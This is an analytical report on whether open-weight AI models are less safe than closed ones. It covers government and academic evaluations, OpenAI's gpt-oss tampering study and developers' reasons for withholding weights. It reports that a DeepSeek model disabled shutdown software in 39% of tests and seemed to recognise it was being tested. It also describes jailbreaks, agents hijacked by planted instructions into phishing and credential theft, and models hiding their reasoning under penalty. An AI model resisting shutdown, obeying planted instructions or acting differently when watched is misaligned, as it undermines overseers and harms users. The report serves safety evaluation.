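The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the US government's main contact point for testing commercial AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, summarises a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other agencies.

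When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

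*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own computers instead of using the company's API. CAISI's 94% figure therefore describes a downloaded copy without DeepSeek's filter. CAISI couldn't test GPT-5 or Claude this way because their weights are private. The 94% is close to DeepSeek's own figure of 85.9% for unfiltered R1 under jailbreaks, although the questions and jailbreaks were different. People using DeepSeek's official app would probably see far fewer unsafe answers.

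The evaluation's political setting is a reason for caution. NIST's announcement quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who called the evaluation a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The president's AI plan had told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and to assess the state of international competition. The evaluation's headline safety numbers for American models are also averages, and its jailbreak result covers one common technique, which American developers may have trained their models to resist. None of this makes the numbers wrong, and DeepSeek's own results support the main one.

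The comparison doesn't separate open from closed models, because gpt-oss has open weights. If the 8% average weights all four American models equally, gpt-oss responded to at most 32% of the malicious requests, even if the other three refused every one. An open model would then have resisted the jailbreak far better than R1-0528 did.

CAISI continued to test open models in 2026. It found that the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American reference models, much as GLM 5.1's did on the virology test. But it also found that GLM-5.2 may be more robust against jailbreaks and agent hijacking than the other Chinese open models CAISI had tested.

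For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI again ran its own copy of the model. It used the settings that DeepSeek recommends, including the system prompt, and reproduced one of the company's published science scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. A badly configured copy of an open model can perform worse than the developer's own service, and without such a check a tester could mistake the fault for a property of the model.

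In July 2026 CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards did not block software exploit development or offensive cyber operations. The testers ran the American closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, to measure what the models could do. On a set of 41 real browser vulnerabilities, the leading American models averaged 76.2% and Kimi K3 32.2%.

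The closed models had no filters in this test, which reverses the usual bias. The test can't show whether the public versions of the American models would have refused, but it suggests that much of their protection against cyber misuse comes from the service around them. Kimi K3's lack of resistance matters in practice because the model can do some damage. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the testers estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours.

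### How alike the open models are

On AIR-Bench, the three open models in the Future of Life Institute's tables score from 0.40 to 0.94, a wider range than the closed models' 0.77 to 0.93. Mistral has the worst result on all four sets of tests, so it has a large effect on any average for the open group.

| Average score | Five closed models | Three open models | Open models without Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
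| HELM Safety (higher is better) | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| AIR-Bench (higher is better) | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| TrustLLM (higher is better) | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| CAIS average (lower is better) | 47.6 | 61.3 | 57.4 |

Without Mistral, the open models are level with the closed ones on TrustLLM and slightly ahead on AIR-Bench, but still behind on the other two benchmarks. On CAIS, most of the remaining gap comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. GLM 5.1 has a better average than Google's or Alibaba's closed model. Alibaba's average leaves out the test of attacks on agents, on which most models do badly, so the comparison favors Alibaba.

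A developer's nationality may explain some of the pattern. The institute thinks the ratings of the Chinese companies without safety frameworks largely reflect China's regulations. Those rules could push Chinese developers, open or closed, towards refusing the kinds of content AIR-Bench covers. Mistral faces different rules, and its score of 0.40 is about half the next-lowest. This is only a guess, because the tables include only one European company.

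DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner comparison, because V3 and R1 share a developer, a base model and a release mode. Without filters, V3 gave unsafe answers to 36.4% of jailbreak attempts and R1 to 85.9%. V3's result isn't far from GPT-4o's 30.4%, which included whatever filters OpenAI was running. R1's additional training evidently left it much easier to manipulate, and DeepSeek released it anyway.

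Later DeepSeek models have improved on some measures, though the company still releases them in the same way. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the Beijing safety group Fangcun AI ran 34 tests on an October 2026 version of V4.1-Flash through DeepSeek's public API. The model did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including scenarios involving blackmail and dangerous tools. But it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests where it was warned that it was about to be shut down. The figure fell to 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so its ordinary behaviour may differ.

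DeepSeek has also begun to pay for outside safety testing. In June, the Future of Life Institute found no public mention of the company having its models tested externally before release. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI, appeared in November. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests for a fee that was agreed in advance and did not depend on the results, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings.

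## What does a developer do differently when it releases both kinds of model?

Comparisons between companies confound release mode with the companies' other differences. Comparing one company's open models with its closed ones holds its leadership, safety staff and public promises roughly constant. OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta have all released both kinds. But the open model is usually smaller or weaker, and a company might reasonably take fewer precautions with a weaker model.

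### OpenAI's delays and the release of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, after postponing the launch twice. Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, put off a June release because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", a reason unrelated to safety. In July, a week before the new launch date, he postponed it again and said the team needed more time for safety tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, who led the research, on why the standard was high: "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI can deprecate, or withdraw from service, only its closed models.

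The larger gpt-oss model has about 117 billion weights and runs on a single graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory. Both gpt-oss models handle only text. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the larger one close to o4-mini, a smaller closed reasoning model, in general ability. OpenAI kept o3, its stronger model at the time, closed.

OpenAI trained its open-weight models mostly as it trains its closed ones. It removed hazardous material from the training data with a filter it had built for GPT-4o, and used its latest safety methods to teach the models to refuse harmful requests. It also tested the larger model under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results.

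The protections on OpenAI's own service did not carry over to its open-weight gpt-oss models. OpenAI warns companies that they may need to add their own safeguards to match those around its models in ChatGPT and the API. It published a "model card" for gpt-oss instead of its usual "system card" because other people would build the systems in which the models run.

OpenAI also avoided directly training the models' chains of thought (the reasoning they write out before answering). It had found that penalising a model for bad thoughts can teach it to hide them while still misbehaving. Anyone who runs gpt-oss can therefore monitor its reasoning, but that reasoning may contain false or unsafe text, so OpenAI advises developers to filter or summarise it before users see it.

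The table compares the released models with o4-mini on OpenAI's own tests. The first three rows are simple averages of the scores OpenAI lists by category.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers in realistic conversations (11 categories, higher is better) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Safe answers under known jailbreaks (4 categories, higher is better) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
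| Following the operator's instructions over the user's (6 tests, higher is better) | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Wrong answers to questions about people (lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.36 |

The larger open model did at least as well as the closed one on refusals and jailbreaks, so OpenAI evidently didn't reduce refusal training on the grounds that users could undo it. The open models were worse at following the operator's instructions when a user tried to override them. That matters more for an open model, because the companies that run it often rely on such instructions as a safeguard. OpenAI doesn't explain this result, but points out that those companies can fine-tune the model to resist attacks they encounter. It attributes the open models' factual errors to their size, since smaller models know less.

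### How dangerous could gpt-oss become after tampering?

OpenAI had already made copies of some closed models that were trained not to refuse requests, so that it could test them. One was ChatGPT agent, which it launched in July 2025. For gpt-oss it went further and trained copies of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The researchers assumed an expert attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build such a model from scratch.

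The extra training reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving the model's general ability. OpenAI's refusal training therefore gives little protection against a capable attacker, so the case for releasing the model depended on how much the altered version could do.

In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the altered copies did about as well as o3 on average. They scored roughly three to five points above DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web access.

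The hacking results were weaker. Extra training raised scores on professional-level puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error, and the scores stayed below o3's. On simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute the low scores to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, that more security training wouldn't fix.

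OpenAI judged these results by two standards. The first was its "High" danger level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model fell below that level. The second was marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of models already available. Wallace and colleagues gave it more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because OpenAI could do little after publishing the weights. On most biology tests, at least one existing open model, such as DeepSeek's R1-0528, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking or Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. OpenAI decided that the release would add little risk.

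The marginal comparison probably overstates the risk that gpt-oss adds, because the researchers gave extra training only to gpt-oss, and the same training might have made the rival models more dangerous too. But Wallace and colleagues warn that if developers judge each release only against existing open models, small increases in risk could add up to a dangerous level. They therefore want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

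They also list ways in which they may have underestimated the danger:

- Their training data was small and missed some skills, such as finding unknown flaws in real software.
- They gave the model only simple tools, and other teams have improved results with more elaborate ones.
- Someone might restore the knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data.
- Most of the biology tests use harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous work.

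The conclusion about hacking applies to a model from August 2025, and newer open models such as Kimi K3 are more capable.

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a closed product, as High in biology less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, as below High. The two decisions are consistent if a High model is acceptable to release only with safeguards on OpenAI's servers. By that logic, a company's open models have to be less dangerous than its closed ones, so release mode affects which models the company releases as well as how it protects them.

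### What the outside reviewers could and couldn't judge

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. The changes included an updated virology test and a new test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, using material that doesn't appear online.

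METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations and later published its own account. OpenAI counts nine of the 17 as adopted, and METR counts eight. METR considers five of its six urgent requests met and the sixth only partly addressed.

The sixth was for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgment, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. It didn't reveal the thresholds or the reasons for them. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because the altered gpt-oss performed close to o3, which was near the threshold for High. METR notes that o3 had already beaten expert scores on three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations. The finding that gpt-oss was below High is therefore OpenAI's own, and outsiders can't check how far below it was.

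The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether to release the weights. It also did not ask METR to consider the case where a well-funded company retrains the model extensively for legitimate biology and then publishes the result for others to use. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account of the review. METR says this approval didn't change its conclusions, though it removed a reference to an early draft at OpenAI's request.

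OpenAI also uses outside testers for closed models, and METR's report on GPT-5 went through a similar approval process. The gpt-oss reviewers, however, examined how well OpenAI had simulated an attacker who had the weights.

### gpt-oss and GPT-5.2 as agents

In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents in simulated versions of more than 50 services, such as Gmail and PayPal. They ran gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.2, a newer closed model, with the same OpenAI agent software. In a direct attack, the user tries to make the agent do harm. In an indirect attack, the user is honest, but someone else plants instructions in an email, tool or other source the agent reads. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action, such as moving money.

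| Result | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 46.5% | 58.8% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 28.5% | 46.7% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 36.2% | 80.5% |

Attacks succeeded less often on the open model, gpt-oss, but it was also far worse at ordinary work. Chen and colleagues say that it complied with most attacks but often failed to carry them out. A model that tries to send stolen data and picks the wrong tool counts as having resisted the attack, even though its developer's safety training did not cause the failure.

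The results by area of work support this reading. In legal work, gpt-oss completed only 9.7% of ordinary tasks but 60.5% of direct attacks, slightly more than GPT-5.2's 59.5%. Direct attacks usually take fewer steps than ordinary tasks, so a weak agent can finish them more easily. On file-system tasks, where both models were fairly capable, 70.0% of direct attacks succeeded against gpt-oss and 83.6% against GPT-5.2.

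The comparison is fairer for telecom customer support and Windows tasks, because the two models were within seven points of each other on ordinary work. The direct attacks still succeeded less often against gpt-oss (56.0% versus 60.7% in telecoms, and 33.3% versus 44.6% on Windows). Indirect attacks succeeded more often against it, by ten points in telecoms and by less than two on Windows. That fits OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss is worse at keeping to the operator's instructions, though two areas are limited evidence.

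Chen and colleagues developed their attacks against GPT-5.1 running in the same OpenAI software and kept the ones that worked. The attacks may therefore work better against GPT-5.2, a closely related model, than against gpt-oss.

The software around the model had a larger effect than the choice between these two models. When Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 in a different agent program, OpenClaw, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 58.8% to 38.6%, with almost no loss on ordinary tasks. The rate for the newer GPT-5.5 in the same program was 28.9%.

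The study doesn't show that opening a model's weights made it safer or more dangerous as an agent. Chen and colleagues do report that agents built on open models were more vulnerable to direct misuse, but their evidence is mainly DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 59.6% in OpenClaw, which again comes from comparing different companies.

### Google's Gemma and Gemini

Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models and keeps Gemini closed. It published a separate safety report for one closed flagship, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The framework behind that report covers four kinds of severe risk: weapons information (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and harmful manipulation. It also includes an exploratory approach to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

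Google's statements about Gemma 4 are more general. In the safety section of Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page, the company broadly claims to treat the model as rigorously as its closed ones. The chip company NVIDIA, which also distributes the 31-billion-weight version, lists some practices that carried over, including filtering the training data for child sexual abuse material, sensitive data, quality and safety. The same listing gives the collection, labelling and properties of the testing data as "undisclosed". These entries describe data sets, so they don't mean that Google ran no safety tests, but an outsider learns much less from them than from a report organised around named dangers.

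The two lines also differ greatly in size and purpose. Google designed the larger Gemma 4 models for consumer graphics cards and the two smallest for phones, where they can run offline. Gemini 3 Pro is a flagship that Google runs on its own servers. Google wrote its framework for frontier models, and a small model may be too weak to need a full report. OpenAI made a similar choice when it ran its tampering study only on the larger gpt-oss model.

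The first step in the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) would make sense for an open model of any size. That step is to identify the capabilities with which a model could cause severe harm "without additional mitigations". Someone who downloads Gemma and strips out its refusals has a model in roughly that condition. If Google tested an altered copy of Gemma 4 and found it far below every danger level, publishing the result would have little downside for Google and would show that the model's size had been a good reason for lighter precautions.

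Google also placed few legal conditions on the models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* download page lists the licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits almost any use. Google says it chose this licence in response to user feedback. OpenAI chose the same licence for gpt-oss but added a usage policy.

### Alibaba's open Qwen models and the closed Max line

Alibaba is the hardest of the four to assess because tests of its open models and its closed Max models seldom use the same questions or cover the same generation. The open Qwen2.5 72B did at least as well as GPT-4o in DeepSeek's 2025 tests, and the closed Qwen3.6-Max led on HELM Safety in 2026, but these results are not directly comparable.

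There is a little evidence on how often Alibaba's open and closed models refuse dangerous biology questions. Wallace and colleagues had to use jailbreaks to get Qwen 3 Thinking, an open model, to answer some questions about biological threats, so Alibaba had trained it to refuse at least some of them. The closed Qwen3.6-Max refused almost none of the hazardous virology questions in the Center for AI Safety's test. The two sets of questions differ, so the comparison can't show that the closed model is less careful, but it doesn't support the idea that Alibaba reserves refusal training for its closed models.

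The Future of Life Institute describes Alibaba's safety work as having two layers, one run by the team that trains Qwen and the other by the company's security team. Alibaba releases the first layer with the weights, but it can use the second only where it runs the model itself. It has, however, published Qwen3Guard so others can add a filter. The institute also credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. The institute recorded one incident in which an Alibaba agent acted without permission, and reviewers thought the company handled it properly.

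Alibaba received these credits while its flagship was closed, and its overall grade was D- in both December 2025 and July 2026. It has kept its newest flagship closed and published only a much smaller model. If it tests the smaller model less, either the model's size or its release mode could be the reason.

### Meta before and after it closed its flagship

Of the four developers, only Meta switched its strongest model from open to closed between two editions of the AI Safety Index, replacing Llama 4 with Muse Spark in April 2026. Meta's overall score rose from 1.10 in December 2025 to 1.32 in July 2026, and it climbed from sixth place to fourth. More generous marking is unlikely to explain the rise, because Meta was the only company whose letter grade improved, and four others' grades fell.

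The index's six domains offer some clues to what changed:

- **Risk Assessment (D+).** Reviewers noted that Meta had carried out more internal and external evaluations, though none for manipulation. The institute also highlighted a bug bounty that covers catastrophic risks. Meta could have done all of this with an open flagship.
- **Safety Frameworks (C-).** Meta's updated framework has more detail on how it identifies risks and imagines threats. Reviewers praised this but found the framework weak on chemical and biological risks, and they objected that its thresholds were undisclosed and that the board had no power over deployment. Closed weights may have helped a little, since they let Meta promise safeguards that it can enforce.
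- **Current Harms (D-).** Closing the flagship should have had its strongest effect here, because the fine-tuning indicator depends directly on it. Reviewers instead dwelt on harm to children, including a $375 million jury finding against the company, and on sexual companion chatbots.
- **Existential Safety (F).** Reviewers welcomed signs that Meta had begun to engage with the most extreme risks, but the grade was still the lowest possible.
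- **Governance and Accountability (D+) and Information Sharing (D+).** Release mode has little or no bearing on the indicators in these two domains.

Through Current Harms, the closure can account for at most about 0.17 points of Meta's 0.22-point rise. A D- means a score below 1.0, and each domain makes up a sixth of the overall score, so the gain could not have been larger even if Meta had scored zero in that domain in December. A gain that large is unlikely, because in July the institute added indicators on major incidents and military use to the domain, and the first gave reviewers new grounds to mark Meta down.

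The rise therefore probably came more from the added testing and the fuller framework than from the closed weights. Meta wrote its first framework while its main models were open, so it didn't need to close them to write a better one. The institute links the recent updates at five companies, including Meta, to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. Companies whose flagship models are open face some of the same deadlines.

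Closing the flagship's weights might still have helped indirectly, since a company that plans to sell access to businesses may invest more in testing, and a stronger model may need more of it. Meta changed its model, release mode, framework and testing within a few months, so a single pair of scores can't separate the effects of these changes. Meta's score also rose even though reviewers found that it, like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had weakened its pledges to pause development.

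Meta's later open releases, Muse Glimmer in August and Muse Spark Open in October, came too late to be included in the July grades. Muse Spark, which Meta first ran as a closed service, is the closest example of one model released both ways. Testing both versions, with and without the filters on Meta's service, could show how far the open version's extra safety training makes up for the lost filters. The difference in size that weakens the other three comparisons would matter much less in this one.

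## Did developers close their weights for safety or for revenue?

Adjusting safety scores for whether weights are open or closed makes sense if developers closed their weights to sell access, but it is misleading if they closed them out of caution. Evidence of their motives has to come from what they wrote and did around the time of the decision.

### Three possible causal diagrams

A causal diagram is a set of factors joined by arrows, where each arrow means that one factor influences another. Three diagrams could explain why safety-branded developers have closed flagships:

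- **The mission closes the weights.** Concern about safety leads a developer to keep its weights private, and closed weights raise its score. The same concern also raises the score in other ways, such as through more testing. Release mode is a mediator here.
- **A sales plan comes first.** A developer plans to sell access to its model. It keeps the weights private because customers might not pay for something they can download, and it presents itself as safe because businesses want a supplier they can trust. Closed weights then raise its score, so the brand and the score go together even if the brand changes nothing.
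- **Mission and release mode are unrelated.** Safety-branded developers happen to have closed flagships, and in a small group this kind of unevenness is common.

*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) uses such diagrams to show which factors an analyst should hold fixed. In the second diagram, the confounder is the developer's sales plan, which outsiders can't see. Holding release mode fixed still removes the bias if the plan affects the score only by leading the developer to close its weights. If sales income also pays for safety staff and long reports, some bias remains.

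In the third diagram, holding release mode fixed does no systematic harm and can correct an imbalance that arose by chance. In June 2026, six of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index had closed flagships, so by a rough calculation, three companies picked at random would all have had closed flagships about 24% of the time (6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7). If Meta and Alibaba count as open because of their earlier releases, the figure falls to about 5%.

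### One adjustment, two opposite results

In this example with invented numbers, twenty developers are scored out of 100, and ten of them are safety-branded. Every developer starts with 30 points. Closed weights add 20, and safety-branded developers get 10 more for their extra testing and planning.

| Invented example | Closed weights | Open weights | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-branded | 8 developers, 60 points each | 2 developers, 40 points each | 56 |
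| Others | 2 developers, 50 points each | 8 developers, 30 points each | 34 |

The safety-branded group leads by 22 points. Among developers with the same release mode, it leads by only 10.

If a sales plan produced both the closed weights and the safety brand, an ordinary developer that copied the safety-branded group's testing and planning would gain 10 points without changing its release mode. The raw lead of 22 points would then overstate the effect of those practices by 12, and adjusting for release mode would remove that bias.

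Now suppose that developers closed their weights because of their safety mission. Without it, only two of the ten safety-branded developers would have closed theirs, as in the other group. The mission led six more to do so, and closing raised each one's score by 20 points, which adds 12 to the group's average. The true effect of the mission is then 22 points, and the adjusted figure of 10 leaves out more than half of it.

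### Total and direct effects

In the second case, the mission's total effect, by every route, is 22 points. Its direct effect, with release mode held fixed, is 10 points. If an analyst wants the total effect but controls for release mode, the estimate loses the other 12 points, which Cinelli and colleagues call "overcontrol bias". Someone who asks what a safety mission achieves needs the total effect, while the direct effect is more useful for judging how careful a developer is in ways that an open-weight developer could copy.

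Estimating the direct effect can also go wrong, as Cinelli and colleagues illustrate with an example from medicine. Babies of mothers who smoke are more likely to die than other babies, but among babies with a low birth weight, those whose mothers smoke are less likely to die. A non-smoker's small baby must be small for some other reason, such as malnutrition, which may be more dangerous than smoking, so the reversal probably doesn't mean that smoking protects small babies.

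A similar bias could affect comparisons of AI developers. A company without a safety mission that keeps its weights closed probably has another reason, such as a product to sell, and the income may pay for work that raises its safety score. Comparing Anthropic only with closed developers would then understate the direct effect of its mission. The bias is probably modest, since Amazon and Microsoft have far more money than Anthropic but scored much lower on their safety frameworks.

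In the AI Safety Index, Anthropic led all the other companies by 1.56 points and those with closed flagships by 1.23. The larger figure is the better estimate of what Anthropic's mission achieved if the company kept its weights closed because of that mission, and the smaller one is better if it did so for revenue. The motive therefore changes the estimate by about a third of a point, or roughly a fifth of the larger lead.

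### OpenAI

Keeping a strong model closed usually serves both safety and revenue, so the decision alone is weak evidence of the developer's motive. OpenAI's record is useful because it covers years when the company had nothing to sell.

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk about an AI project whose technology would belong to the world, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects messages released by OpenAI and through the lawsuit between the two men. On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, qualified that idea in response to an article about a sudden, very rapid improvement in AI. He wrote that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense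 to start being less open", and Musk replied "Yup".

This is a safety argument, written more than four years before OpenAI sold access to a model. In the same email, according to VentureBeat, Sutskever also gave a practical reason for openness, saying that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes".

OpenAI (2024) says its leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year for computing. In total, the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In late 2017 the leaders, including Musk, decided to create a for-profit company, which OpenAI presents as a way to pursue its mission.

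In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating model, but withheld the full version, citing the risk of misuse for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, after reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI was not yet selling access to its models through an API, so safety explains the decision better than sales do. However, critics called the decision a publicity stunt, and OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019, when attention from investors was valuable.

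OpenAI launched its API in June 2020 and gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the models. The income would pay for research, safety and policy work, most people couldn't run such large models, and an API made it easier to respond to misuse. In September it gave an exclusive licence to GPT-3, the model behind the API, to Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft got much deeper access than outsiders, who could use the model only through OpenAI's service.

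In March 2023 OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4's size and training from its technical report, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at that point, though he expected safety to overtake it. In the same interview he predicted that people would come to see open-sourcing AI as "just not wise". *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source* (Confino, 2023) uses that phrase to explain why OpenAI changed course.

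In his 2024 lawsuit, Musk attributed the change to money and called OpenAI a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). The emails weaken his case on one point, since he had accepted in 2016 that OpenAI would become less open. But they don't show that safety was still the main reason once OpenAI had customers.

OpenAI's record supports both motives. The safety argument came first, and the commercial one grew stronger after 2019. This order conflicts with the second diagram, in which a sales plan produces the safety brand. OpenAI promised to benefit all of humanity years before it planned to sell anything, so a sales plan can't have created the brand, though it could have helped sustain it later.

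OpenAI's own account suggests that its mission required expensive computing, which required revenue, which in turn required closed weights. Release mode is then a mediator, even though the immediate reason for closing the weights was money, and the points gained this way would technically belong to the mission's total effect. But the mission in that account was to build very advanced AI for everyone's benefit, and needing computing power is not the same as being concerned about misuse.

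### Anthropic

Anthropic's safety brand and its plans for a commercial model appeared close together, so the order of events is less helpful for judging why it closed its weights than it is for OpenAI.

The best evidence for a safety motive is Anthropic's decision to delay releasing Claude, which probably cost the company money. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. It released Claude only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. But Anthropic could have delayed the launch for safety and still kept the weights private for commercial reasons.

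Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that the scaling-up of open models was heading down a dangerous path. That September, Anthropic's first safety framework committed the company to protecting its weights better against theft as its models became more dangerous, which a developer can't do once it has published the weights. Good security also protects a trade secret, so the commitment is consistent with either safety or revenue as the motive.

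Other evidence points towards revenue. Anthropic earns its money mainly by selling access to Claude. In a July 2025 interview, Amodei called open source a "red herring" and said he judges a competitor by whether its model is better. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied the US government for help competing against Chinese open models or against distillation, which means training a new model on an existing one's output. Distillation can both spread dangerous abilities and create cheaper rivals, so opposing it could serve either safety or revenue.

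Anthropic's choice to keep the weights of its old models closed is harder to explain by the risk of misuse alone. Its first Claude models are much weaker than open models that anyone can now download, so publishing their weights would help criminals very little. OpenAI and Google publish the weights of models weaker than their flagships, but Anthropic publishes none. The company may want to protect its methods or avoid the work of a release. It could also argue that revealing its methods would speed up a dangerous race, which would be a safety reason other than misuse.

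The evidence supports both motives for Anthropic too. Its warnings about open release make a safety motive credible for its strongest models, but its refusal to publish any weights probably has a commercial motive as well. This puts the effect of its mission on the index between 1.23 and 1.56 points.

### Meta

Meta is the clearest example of how revenue affects release mode, because Mark Zuckerberg explained the connection himself. In his July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, he wrote that "selling access to AI models isn’t our business model", as quoted in Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay*. Publishing the Llama models therefore didn't undercut Meta's revenue, though he said it would undercut closed providers' revenue. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's platform, after Meta had spent years building apps under other companies'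 rules.

The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) describes a less flattering commercial reason offered by sceptics, that Meta had come late to AI and wanted to disrupt the field by giving away a powerful model. On both accounts, Meta opened its models because openness suited its business. Zuckerberg also argued in the letter that open models would be safer, but the commercial case was enough on its own.

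Mark Zuckerberg's letter also implies that Meta would have less reason to publish its models if it sold access to them. His tone had changed by 30 July 2025, when he wrote in a memo on "personal superintelligence" that new safety concerns meant Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open-source. On a call with investors the same day, he wondered whether sharing very large models mainly helped competitors.

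Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model on 8 April 2026. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, later gave a safety reason. Telecom Live quotes him telling Bloomberg that the model had "triggered some high risk areas" early in training, particularly in biology. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, supports the claim that there was a risk. Meta concluded that without safeguards the model would probably reach the "high risk" level for chemical and biological threats in its framework.

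Meta lowered its estimate of the risk to "moderate or lower" after adding refusals, systems to detect and deter repeated misuse, and monitoring of users' behaviour over time. The last two work only on a service that Meta controls, so if Meta had published the weights in April, it would have lost both of these protections, which were part of the basis for its decision to launch.

The report also has results that make an open release look less dangerous. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on tests of high-risk steps in chemical and biological work. The strongest open model scored 56.3 on biological threats, against 50.0 for Muse Spark, and the two tied at 92.0 on carrying out operations. Muse Spark led only on chemical threats, 66.7 to 53.3. These tests cover a small part of what an attacker would need, but they suggest that publishing Muse Spark would have added little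 to the biological capabilities people could already download.

Meta also had commercial reasons to close the model. Muse Spark was the first product of a research unit on which Meta had spent billions of dollars (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). The Decoder noted that this spending had to start paying for itself, and that Meta was offering select users a private preview of an API. But sales can't have been the immediate purpose of the launch, because the model mainly powered Meta's own free assistant. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) also reported that Meta planned to release a version under an open-source licence, so Meta evidently saw closure as temporary for at least that version.

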